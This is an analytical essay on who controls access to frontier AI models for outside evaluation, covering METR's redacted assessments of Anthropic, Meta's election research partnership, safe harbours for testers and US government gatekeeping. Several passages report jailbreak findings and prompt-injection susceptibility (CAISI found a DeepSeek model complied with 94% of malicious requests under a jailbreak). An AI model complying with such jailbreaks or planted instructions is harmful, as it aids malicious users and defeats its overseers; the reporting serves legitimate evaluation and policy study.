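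Embedded evaluators also see more secrets, which gives companies more reason to want control. On 13 October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had been pushing for a large say over what evaluators could publish. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) summarises the story, which relied on two unnamed people who knew about the talks. Both companies feared that evaluators working inside them could carry trade secrets to rivals. The ideas under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators and banning them from working at two AI companies at once.

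In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators the freedom to publish their main findings unedited, and OpenAI made a similar promise a few days later. But the two sources said both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this account didn't fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve new firms' reports until those firms know its models better. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It said that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. That would be a narrower power than the written approval in its 2025 contracts.

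Neither reply is a full denial. Anthropic's reply also raises a question about Faculty, which was new to the role in September. If Anthropic treats Faculty as a new firm, the evaluator that Anthropic pays is also the one whose reports need Anthropic's approval. A company could reasonably check a newcomer's work for mistakes, but it could do that by sending comments that the newcomer is free to ignore.

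Less strict control can also work. According to one contract that Reuters saw, the AI companies already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced its terms for METR. It gave up any veto over publication but can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, lists customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture among the examples. METR may publicly describe the redactions and say whether it thinks they are justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. However, Anthropic decides whether something belongs in a category, so it could require more redactions by interpreting the categories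 broadly.

METR had accepted worse terms for its review of another part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed the entire review, though it didn't and required no redactions. The three METR authors made minor changes after hearing from Anthropic but kept all their conclusions. They had agreed to the work before the October announcement and expected different terms in future.

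There is no common standard yet for which terms are acceptable. Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, by Anthropic's summary, commits them to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators. A company could claim to have kept that pledge even if its evaluator needed the company's approval for every page it published. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding and independence.

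### What METR published in November 2026

METR's assessment of 5 November is the best available test of these arrangements. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews with Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it used free tokens (units of model use) from Anthropic, mostly to analyse data.

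METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very unsure of this figure and would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Some of the evidence came from an index that combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

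That number depends on the method of analysis. Other choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR offered two explanations for the lower result: Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than those of other companies. METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

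Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August risk report that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, which METR had read. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. Anthropic thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that a figure above two was plausible.

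METR used numbers from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one of Anthropic's leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than Anthropic's public wording, "less than two". The public wording was a defensible summary of Anthropic's central estimate, but it left out the uncertainty, and readers couldn't have known that without the private version.

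The difference mattered because Anthropic has an early warning threshold for the risks of automated research. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

So Anthropic let an evaluator publish a finding that contradicted it, and this wasn't the first time. In May, METR (2026) had reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research, and judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR later updated this review and made both versions available with an explanation of the differences.

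These cases are evidence against the view that a company with editing rights will suppress all criticism, but they are fairly mild. In November METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk was low, and disagreed about a threshold and the wording of a public report. We don't know what would happen if METR concluded, a week before a model's launch, that it was too dangerous to release.

### What readers cannot check

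Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from the November assessment, but METR published a table of what it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what had been removed. Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This was the public-interest half of the explanation it later gave to the House of Commons committee.

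The terms were also broader than the ones Anthropic had announced three weeks earlier. In October, Anthropic described narrow categories of redaction, but METR wrote in November that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment. The terms may differ because the work began in August, before the announcement, or because the categories are not as narrow as Anthropic described them.

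METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. Redacting such evidence matters more than redacting one clear measurement would, even to a reader who trusts METR, because a different expert might have looked at the same material and settled on 1.4 or 2.5. Brinsa describes the estimate of about two as the judgment of most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment, which suggests that it wasn't unanimous even among people who had seen the evidence.

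Cotra (2026) had raised a more general version of this problem in September, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Financial auditors have standard accounts to check and settled rules for checking them. But AI companies rarely make cleanly verifiable claims about the risk of losing control of AI, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgment.

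Anthropic responds that some of the information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it shows the evidence to evaluators and lets them publish reasoned conclusions. This is much better than no outside review, but the public has to trust METR's judgment, and other researchers get little help in improving on METR's methods. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's interpretation of the evidence without publishing any secrets, but Anthropic would have to admit that evaluator too.

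### Refusals and secret funding

Readers need to know which requests for access a company refused as well as what it redacted, because a company doesn't need to redact information it never showed the evaluator. Evaluators may not be free to tell them. Under OpenAI's contract extracts, the terms of the agreement are confidential, as is information about OpenAI's business and technology. A tester who asked for a version of the model without safeguards but received only the standard one might need OpenAI's permission to disclose that.

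METR had more freedom over the text in its pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI earlier in 2026. It sent the companies a draft of the public report a week before publication, as a courtesy and not for approval. But METR mentioned redactions only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some interesting supporting details were redacted without any note. Each company could also have left the pilot without public disclosure, so readers can't treat an evaluator's silence about a company as a good sign.

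METR has said that it wanted to dispel the idea that it officially oversees all the leading AI companies and would tell the public about anything really concerning. It also considered the companies' willingness to share access and information a bigger bottleneck than its own capacity or expertise.

A contract can also keep a funder secret. OpenAI's undisclosed funding of the FrontierMath benchmark caused a public dispute in January 2025. Epoch AI, the research group that built the benchmark, said its contract had barred it from disclosing the funding until around the launch of OpenAI's o3 model in December 2024. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch conceded that the group should have pushed harder for the right to tell contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. Epoch said it would reserve some problems that OpenAI hadn't seen for an independent test.

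OpenAI had announced that o3 solved about 25% of the problems, when earlier models had solved about 2%. In April 2025 Epoch tested the public version of o3, which solved about 10%. The gap doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, because the public version differed from the one announced and OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test. But Epoch had no written promise to show people who suspected it had. If Epoch's contract had let it name OpenAI from the beginning, the mathematicians could have decided whether they still wanted to contribute, and readers could have waited for a test on unseen problems before believing the score.

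## What happens when a company decides which critics may study it?

METR and Faculty have agreements with the company they evaluate. Most researchers who want to study a technology company have no agreement with it, and the company may not want them to study it. Social media companies have dealt with uninvited researchers for much longer than AI companies have.

### Facebook and the Ad Observatory

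In 2020 Laura Edelson and Damon McCoy, who research computer security at New York University (NYU), asked Facebook users to install a browser extension called Ad Observer. It copied the political ads that each volunteer saw, and the researchers published the results on a website called the Ad Observatory. Journalists in several states used the site to report on that year's election. The researchers didn't need Facebook to give them data, but its terms of service banned this kind of automated collection.

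Facebook warned the researchers before they launched the extension. Two weeks before the presidential election, it sent a letter demanding that they stop. In August 2021 it disabled both researchers' accounts and that of a lead engineer. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute (2021), a free-speech group whose lawyers represented the researchers, Facebook did so hours after Edelson told it that they were studying disinformation on the platform on 6 January, the day of the attack on the US Capitol.

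Facebook said it was protecting its users' privacy. In *Research Cannot Be the Justification for Compromising People's Privacy* (Clark, 2021), one of its product directors wrote that the extension also collected data about people who had neither installed it nor consented. He linked the decision to a privacy order against the company from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection regulator.

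Two days after the bans, the FTC publicly contradicted him. Samuel Levine, the acting head of its consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not bar "exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest". By then, Facebook had admitted that the order didn't require the bans. Levine hoped the company was not using privacy as a pretext, but did not accuse it of doing so.

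Facebook could have had a real privacy concern even though it was wrong about the order. But the journalist Julia Angwin noted in an interview with Edelson that Facebook had acted against the researchers personally and not against the supposedly dangerous extension. Facebook's best evidence of good faith is that it had offered the researchers a different data set, on how advertisers targeted their ads in the 2020 election. Clark said it was more comprehensive than theirs and that they declined it. But Facebook had compiled that data set, so nobody could use it alone to check whether Facebook's records were complete. The timing of the bans is suspicious but proves little, because Facebook had been threatening to act since October.

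### Meta's study of the 2020 election

During the same dispute, Facebook (now Meta) was giving other academics, some also at NYU, far deeper access. Facebook (2020) announced that 17 outside researchers would work with its staff to study how Facebook and Instagram affected the US election. It said it had not selected them. The founders of Social Science One, an organisation that arranges research partnerships with companies, recommended Talia Stroud and Joshua Tucker to the company, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts To Understand How Facebook and Instagram*. Stroud and Tucker then chose the other 15.

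Meta covered the costs of the research, but the academics took no pay. They also had much more control than OpenAI's 2025 contracts gave its outside testers.

| | The academics | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Proposed and selected the questions | Could refuse for legal, privacy or practical reasons |
| Raw data | Could check the code but did not hold the data | Held the data and prepared it for analysis |
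| Analysis and text | Had the final say | Could comment |
| Publication | Published in academic journals | Could remove confidential or personal information but not block results |

The first four papers appeared in July 2023. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) summarises three experiments on volunteers. The researchers showed one group the newest posts first instead of letting an algorithm rank them, removed reshared posts for another, and showed a third fewer posts from politically like-minded sources. Each change altered what people saw, and Facebook users who saw the newest posts first got 68.8% more content from untrustworthy sources. But none noticeably affected political attitudes over three months.

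Later papers had similar results. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) paid about 35,000 users to deactivate their accounts before the election, 27% of them for six weeks and the rest for one week. The effects on polarisation were close to zero. In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, many of the same researchers removed political ads from people's feeds and found no detectable effects on a range of political outcomes, including turnout. That paper discloses that several of the academics, including both chairs, have received research grants from Meta.

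Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, observed the project as an independent rapporteur. He spent more than 500 hours in its meetings and conducted 41 interviews. In a 2023 commentary in *Science*, he judged the work rigorous and trustworthy but called it "independence by permission" and advised against using it as a model. He explained his reasons to Hendrix (2023) in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*.

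Wagner worried most that the academics depended on Meta to tell them what was possible. They had refused to become temporary Meta employees, which protected their independence but meant they couldn't access the raw data directly. One team wanted data on who follows whom, and Meta said no. After *Science* had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher mentioned that another team in the project was using a different kind of network data. Wagner couldn't tell whether Meta had held something back or the two sides had misunderstood each other. Former employees told him that Meta's researchers would answer questions truthfully but were unlikely to volunteer information.

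Meta also influenced which results came out first. Its researchers expected the experiments on people's feeds to show small effects, and recommended finishing those papers before the others. This helped Meta's reputation, but there was an innocent explanation, since the experiments were also the quickest to analyse. Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, then used the results to defend the company, writing that they added to evidence that its platforms alone do not cause harmful polarisation. Wagner thought some of Clegg's claims went further than the papers did. The academics had stopped Meta from releasing Clegg's statement before the papers came out, but couldn't stop it afterwards.

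The academics have defended the project but not Meta's power over data. Tucker told Times Higher Education that the findings showed how valuable it was for platforms to share data with outsiders. Allcott and colleagues stress that they registered their analysis plan before they had the data and that Meta could not block any result. Later critics wrote that such projects had let industry partners control how variables were coded. Two of the academics, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), rejected this in a letter to the journal titled *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, but agreed that it is a problem for corporations to have so much power over access.

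The critics' *Reply to González-Bailón et al* raised a more serious objection. During the study period, Meta had used emergency "break glass" measures that changed the algorithm to reduce polarisation, and the original papers did not explicitly mention them. If the ordinary feed was less polarising than usual at the time, comparing it with a newest-first feed would understate the harm the algorithm normally does. *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research* (Heiss and Freiling, 2026) reports that the researchers acknowledged the changes could have affected their results. Giving academics control over the analysis and the text doesn't solve this problem, because Meta was still running the product they were measuring.

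### Testing an AI model without an invitation

Edelson and McCoy could study Facebook without its help because volunteers shared their feeds. AI researchers could similarly ask volunteers for their chatbot conversations, but those would only show how a model answered the questions people happened to ask. To find out whether a model will help someone make malware, a researcher has to ask it for that help, which normally requires an account that the company can close.

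Outside research on an AI model often means breaking the company's rules. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) reports that the terms for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did not allow researchers to jailbreak the models, even to assess threats to national security. It says AI companies often obstruct safety research through such terms or by suspending researchers who report flaws. Yet many of the same companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems.

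Safeguards can block a legitimate test even when nobody suspends the tester. The companies have good reason to refuse requests for malware, and a filter that checks only the request can't reliably tell a researcher from a criminal. A company could solve this by exempting researchers it has vetted, but then it decides who counts as a researcher. It may also reject applicants without giving a reason, as Anthropic's access programme for outside safety researchers does.

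Researchers have proposed a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects people who test in good faith from lawsuits or losing their accounts. The idea predates current AI models. In 2018 the Knight Institute asked Facebook to create one for public-interest research and journalism, and more than 200 researchers supported the request the next year. If Facebook had agreed, the safe harbour might have covered Ad Observer.

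In 2024, researchers including Shayne Longpre and Kevin Klyman reviewed the policies of seven leading AI developers and found that none comprehensively protected outside testers. More than 350 people signed an open letter that March calling for a safe harbour. When Stanford HAI summarised the work in February 2025, it still reported that no major developer offered comprehensive protection. Companies may have changed their policies since, so these findings are not a guide to what a researcher can safely do in December 2026.

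Partial protection existed even then, mostly for people who look for security flaws. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024) describes a workshop at which Ilona Cohen of HackerOne, which runs programmes for reporting flaws, said these programmes had reduced participants' legal risk. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, said the law also needed to cover research on problems such as bias and harmful outputs. A company can therefore truthfully say it has a safe harbour even if it doesn't protect most safety researchers.

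A company that promises not to sue a researcher may still close the researcher's account in the middle of a project. If the company alone decides what "good faith" means, it can withdraw the protection just when a critic needs it. A safe harbour also wouldn't have helped the researcher in our first example, who wanted to test Claude Mythos, because it protects only people who already have access.

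### Researchers who never apply

Suppose 100 researchers want to test a model. Sixty don't apply because they expect the company to refuse, and the company admits 30 of the other 40. It can then report that it approves 75% of applications, although only 30% of the interested researchers got in. If the 60 who didn't apply include its harshest critics, the research it permits will probably be too favourable, even if it judged every application fairly.

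There is little direct evidence of how often this happens with AI. Stanford HAI says that social media companies' restrictions, together with federal law, have discouraged research on their platforms, and it expects similar problems with AI. At the 2024 workshop, Geiger said that real examples of research that never happened would help the case for legal protection. Such examples are hard to collect because when a researcher drops an idea, there is no rejection letter to document it.

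Other people never apply because they lack the money or equipment to run the test. The academics in Meta's study could afford to work without pay from the company, but Wagner doubts that many experts in other countries could. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) looks at this problem in 12 African projects that evaluated AI between 2022 and 2025. It distinguishes authority over the design of a test from authority over the resources the test needs, including computing power, data, funding and access to the models.

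African teams often designed their own tests but lacked independent resources to run them. The research community Masakhane designed Uhura, a test of scientific knowledge and truthfulness in African languages, but relied on free credits from OpenAI to run it, and some of its co-authors worked for a model provider. Adan and colleagues rated the team only partly independent. The team behind another test, IrokoBench, had to combine five short-term sources of computing power. Only two projects reached high independence: Sunbird AI in Uganda, which had a foundation grant, and the South African project SAfriSenti, which mainly used its university's hardware. None of the projects documented access to a proprietary model before its release, so their findings came too late to affect the decision to release it.

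The study also examined three joint tests by the international network of government AI safety institutes. In a 2025 exercise, Kenya's institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the published records don't show it running any models. Singapore and the UK led the exercise, and the scoring followed their methods. Automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya had contributed Kiswahili, and its experts were well placed to notice such errors, but they did not control the scoring.

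Poverty doesn't fully explain this pattern, since Canada had no documented role in running models either. The records also can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted to run them. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between control of resources and independence is partly true by definition, because they count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence. Their more useful finding is that control over the design alone never made a project more than partly independent. Counting refusals wouldn't reveal this, because a project can depend on a company or a foreign institute that has never refused it anything.

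### Researchers who soften their findings

A researcher who already has access may soften criticism to keep it. Suppose continued access is worth ten future papers to the researcher, and blunt wording would add half a paper's worth of value to the current one. The researcher is better off softening the wording if they think bluntness has more than a 5% chance of ending the access (0.5 ÷ 10). This incentive exists whenever the company can withdraw access and the researcher thinks it might, even if the company never threatens anyone or wants gentler criticism.

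Adan and colleagues cite Meredith Whittaker's 2021 argument that researchers who depend on industry resources feel this pressure even without censorship, but their own study didn't measure it. Deborah Raji, who has worked as an AI auditor, told the 2024 workshop that auditors lack protection against retaliation. That makes the fear reasonable but doesn't show how many people act on it.

The strongest evidence comes from other industries and mostly concerns funding. Heiss and Freiling describe a review of research on sugary drinks, obesity and diabetes in which most industry-funded studies found no effect, while nearly all independent ones found harm. They warn that access to data could create a sense of obligation, as funding can. But they say platforms' influence on research is hard to prove, and call for systematic comparisons of social media research with and without industry involvement.

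Researchers who depend on a company can still be candid about it. Some of the academics in Meta's study were long-standing critics of the company, and they opposed its publicity while they still needed its cooperation for more than a dozen further papers. METR contradicted Anthropic while relying on it for access. But candid cases are easier to find, because researchers who had softened their findings would be unlikely to say so.

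In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), researchers used a browser extension to reorder volunteers' feeds on X without the company's help. They showed people more or less content hostile to the other party or to democratic norms, and this changed how people felt about the other party. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist at the University of Oviedo, said the result appeared to contradict the study that Meta had approved. Comparing the two isn't enough to show that researchers are more likely to find harm when they don't need permission, because the X experiment lasted a week, used a different platform, and changed the amount of hostile content directly, which Meta's experiments did not. A better test would give two groups of researchers the same AI model and the same questions, and let the company withdraw access from only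 one group.

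## Are governments neutral gatekeepers of AI models?

The US government has its own stakes in who gets access to AI models, and in June 2026 it began to influence who could use OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest ones. Governments are still obvious candidates to take over decisions about access, because they don't sell AI models and so have less reason than the two companies to fear a critical researcher.

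### What a government may want besides safety

Governments want to use AI models themselves, so officials who need a model may approve it too quickly. On 5 June 2026, President Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

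A government may want its country to stay ahead of others. Trump's executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists "our global AI dominance" among its aims. This preference isn't corrupt, since an elected government answers to its own voters, but a neutral gatekeeper would count the gains and losses of people in every country.

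Suppose a British hospital wants a model that can find flaws in its software. Access would bring 10 units of benefit, 2 of them to Americans, and 5 units of expected harm, 3 of them to Americans. A neutral gatekeeper would grant access (10 − 5 = 5). Even an honest, well-informed American official would refuse if they counted only the effects on Americans (2 − 3 = −1).

A government could also have a financial interest in which models it approves. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Trump has floated the idea of the government owning part of the leading AI companies. The government had already agreed to take 10% of the chipmaker Intel. A government that owned shares in one developer would profit from delaying that developer's competitors. If it owned equal shares in all of them, it would have no reason to favour one over another,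 but it would have a reason to approve releases in general.

Control over access also gives a government leverage in other disputes with a company. Officials could delay a model's release until the company conceded in a contract dispute.

### The executive order of 2 June

The order set up a review that is voluntary for developers. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency for electronic spying, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Both the test and the threshold are classified. A developer can give the government a covered model up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together. The 30 days come before this first limited release, so the public may wait longer.

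Trump was due to sign an earlier draft of the executive order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR, says that draft gave the government up to 90 days, while some in the industry wanted 14.

The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) finds it significant that the NSA, an intelligence agency, has the final say on the threshold rather than a civilian body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The NSA knows more than a civilian regulator about what foreign hackers can already do. But the Congressional Research Service expects agencies to examine models for offensive as well as defensive uses. An agency that breaks into foreign computers benefits from seeing a new hacking tool early, because it can use the tool to find flaws and exploit them until someone repairs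 them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used the reviews this way.

The order rules out mandatory licensing. It names no statute that would allow licensing, and Just Security, a legal journal, argues that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose licensing without such a statute. The order also gives no one a right to enforce its terms against the government. This wording is standard, but it means a security firm left off a partner list can't sue under the order to find out why.

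### The ban on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days later, on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used a compulsory power to order Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it suspended both models for everyone.

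The government issued the order under export-control law. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, called it the first known American use of export-control powers of this kind. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, the government cited concerns about "emerging and foundational technologies" essential to national security. That phrase appears in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts most decisions made under it from the court review that government agencies ordinarily face.

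Lutnick's letter gave no details of the danger. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said officials had described one narrow jailbreak, and only verbally. The jailbreak consisted of asking Fable 5 to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic said the technique had found a few minor flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak.

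Anthropic was defending its own product, but it had some outside support. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who now works for an AI security company, reviewed an analysis of the Fable research by Amazon and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose. Amazon had alerted the White House to the jailbreak, according to the Stimson Center. Amazon has invested in Anthropic, so its warning deserves more weight than one from a company that only competes with Anthropic.

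In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior government official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, and said its behaviour had damaged trust. This doesn't contradict Stamos, who was talking about how dangerous the jailbreak was, because Anthropic could have handled a minor flaw badly. But if that was the reason for the ban, the government was using a power meant for dangerous technology to punish a company's conduct.

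On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of American security firms and infrastructure operators. Fable 5, which has stronger safeguards, stayed offline. This could make sense, because giving a more dangerous model to a small group of known users can be safer than giving a less dangerous one to the general public.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. The German broadcaster DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to several conditions, including proactive work on security problems. The government never published a standard that Fable 5 had failed, so outsiders can't tell whether the model became safer in those 18 days or the two sides simply reached a deal.

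### How voluntary is the review?

At the administration's request, OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June, giving access to about 20 customers. O'Brien says the administration had approved these customers. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying it had "shared" their participation with the government. Sharing a list is different from needing approval for it, although a company would probably drop a name that officials objected to.

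OpenAI said that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI approval for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the review was voluntary in name only because the ban on Anthropic's models implicitly threatened every other developer.

A company could accept a delay to avoid a ban even if officials never threaten one. Suppose, as a rough illustration, that each day of delay before a launch costs a company 1 unit, and each day offline after a launch costs it 5 because existing customers are let down. OpenAI's 12-day wait for the reported green light would then have cost 12, while a ban as long as Anthropic's, at 18 days, would cost 90. On these numbers, a company should accept the delay if it thinks refusing carries more than about a 13% chance of such a ban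 (12 ÷ 90).

In mid-July CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the government was also taking control of the partner lists. One of them said that future releases through Anthropic's Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar scheme, Daybreak, would need explicit government approval for each partner. CNBC also reported that a new programme, Gold Eagle, would put the White House in charge of deciding which companies could use new models. Under the June order, that programme was only supposed to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws.

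A White House official denied that the government approves releases, telling CNBC that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". That may be true legally, but it's harder to believe given what happened in June, when one company could no longer sell its models and the other delayed a planned launch.

The administration finished the framework for the voluntary reviews by its 1 August deadline. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reports that the administration would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using the framework. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, wrote that even the range of models it covers was unclear. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent.

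| Measure | Legal basis | What remains in force |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order, 2 June | The president's general authority; no specific statute named | The order; its framework was finished in August but unpublished in mid-October |
| Ban on foreign access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, 12 June | Export-control law | Nothing; lifted on 30 June |
| Limited release of GPT-5.6 Sol, 26 June | A government request | Nothing, after the reported approval of 8 July |
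| Approval of partner lists, reported in July | None published | Unclear; the White House says companies decide |

Lutnick's letter of 30 June removed the need for a licence to export either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). But the government still has the power to act the same way against another model.

### Keeping new models from British testers

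The UK AI Security Institute normally tests new models before their public release. On 22 September 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold the new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) summarises the story, which traced the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly's article appeared.

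A senior US official defended the request by telling Politico that the developers were American and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". This is an argument for letting the US go first, but it isn't a safety argument. The official didn't claim that the British institute might leak or misuse a model.

The policy could have an unstated security reason. If a model has a dangerous new ability, the US government may want to know before any other government, including a friendly one. However, the British institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June. Either the policy is newer than the official implied, or American testers finished early enough in June for the institute to test the model too.

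A delay also puts Americans at risk. The British institute might find a flaw that American testers missed, which the developer could then fix for all its customers. If the institute has to wait until after the launch, people will already be using the model when testing begins. Conner lists as an open question whether the secret framework stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, an American company that wants the British institute to test its model too needs permission from the US government.

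### Customer, opponent and gatekeeper

When Lutnick ordered the ban, another part of the US government was already fighting Anthropic in court. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued.

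Courts have reached different results on two designations made under different laws, as the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

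In its reasoning, the majority treats Anthropic as a gatekeeper with its own interests. A government that depends on Claude for military work has to trust that Anthropic won't change the model or restrict it in a crisis. Other AI companies had the same worry about Claude Fable 5's hidden limits.

Neither the California finding of retaliation nor the appeals court's ruling was about the June export ban, so they don't show whether the Commerce Department was retaliating or had a good reason to act. The ban came a few months after the Pentagon dispute, but the timing alone is weak evidence of a connection.

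The government's treatment of OpenAI is better evidence, though mixed. The administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 even though the company had signed a contract to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified systems. This suggests that officials' concerns went beyond one disobedient supplier. But Anthropic received an order rather than a request, possibly because Fable 5 was already on sale with a reported flaw, while OpenAI hadn't yet launched its model.

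The government's position on Anthropic also changed quickly. RUSI reports that Trump said in June, after a meeting at the G7 summit, that the company was no longer a national security threat. But the government kept defending the designation. Officials may have had separate reasons for each decision, but a company could not know whether a concession to the Pentagon would help it with the Commerce Department. As with Anthropic's limits on Fable 5, internal records would be the best evidence of motive.

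### Testing a rival country's models

A government can also be an interested evaluator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, belongs to NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. RUSI notes that CAISI's mandate has shifted towards national security. In September 2025 NIST published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, which compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks.

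CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek models and ran them on its own servers, so DeepSeek could not refuse access or edit the report. The best American model outperformed the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cybersecurity tasks. When CAISI used a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their work.

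Anyone with enough computing power can download the same DeepSeek models and repeat the tests that used public benchmarks. But CAISI also used private benchmarks, which it built with universities and other federal agencies. Keeping the questions secret stops developers from training on them and outsiders from checking whether they were fair. Two of the American models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, were available only through their developers, who can change or retire them. So an outsider could repeat some of the DeepSeek results but might be unable to repeat the comparison with the American models.

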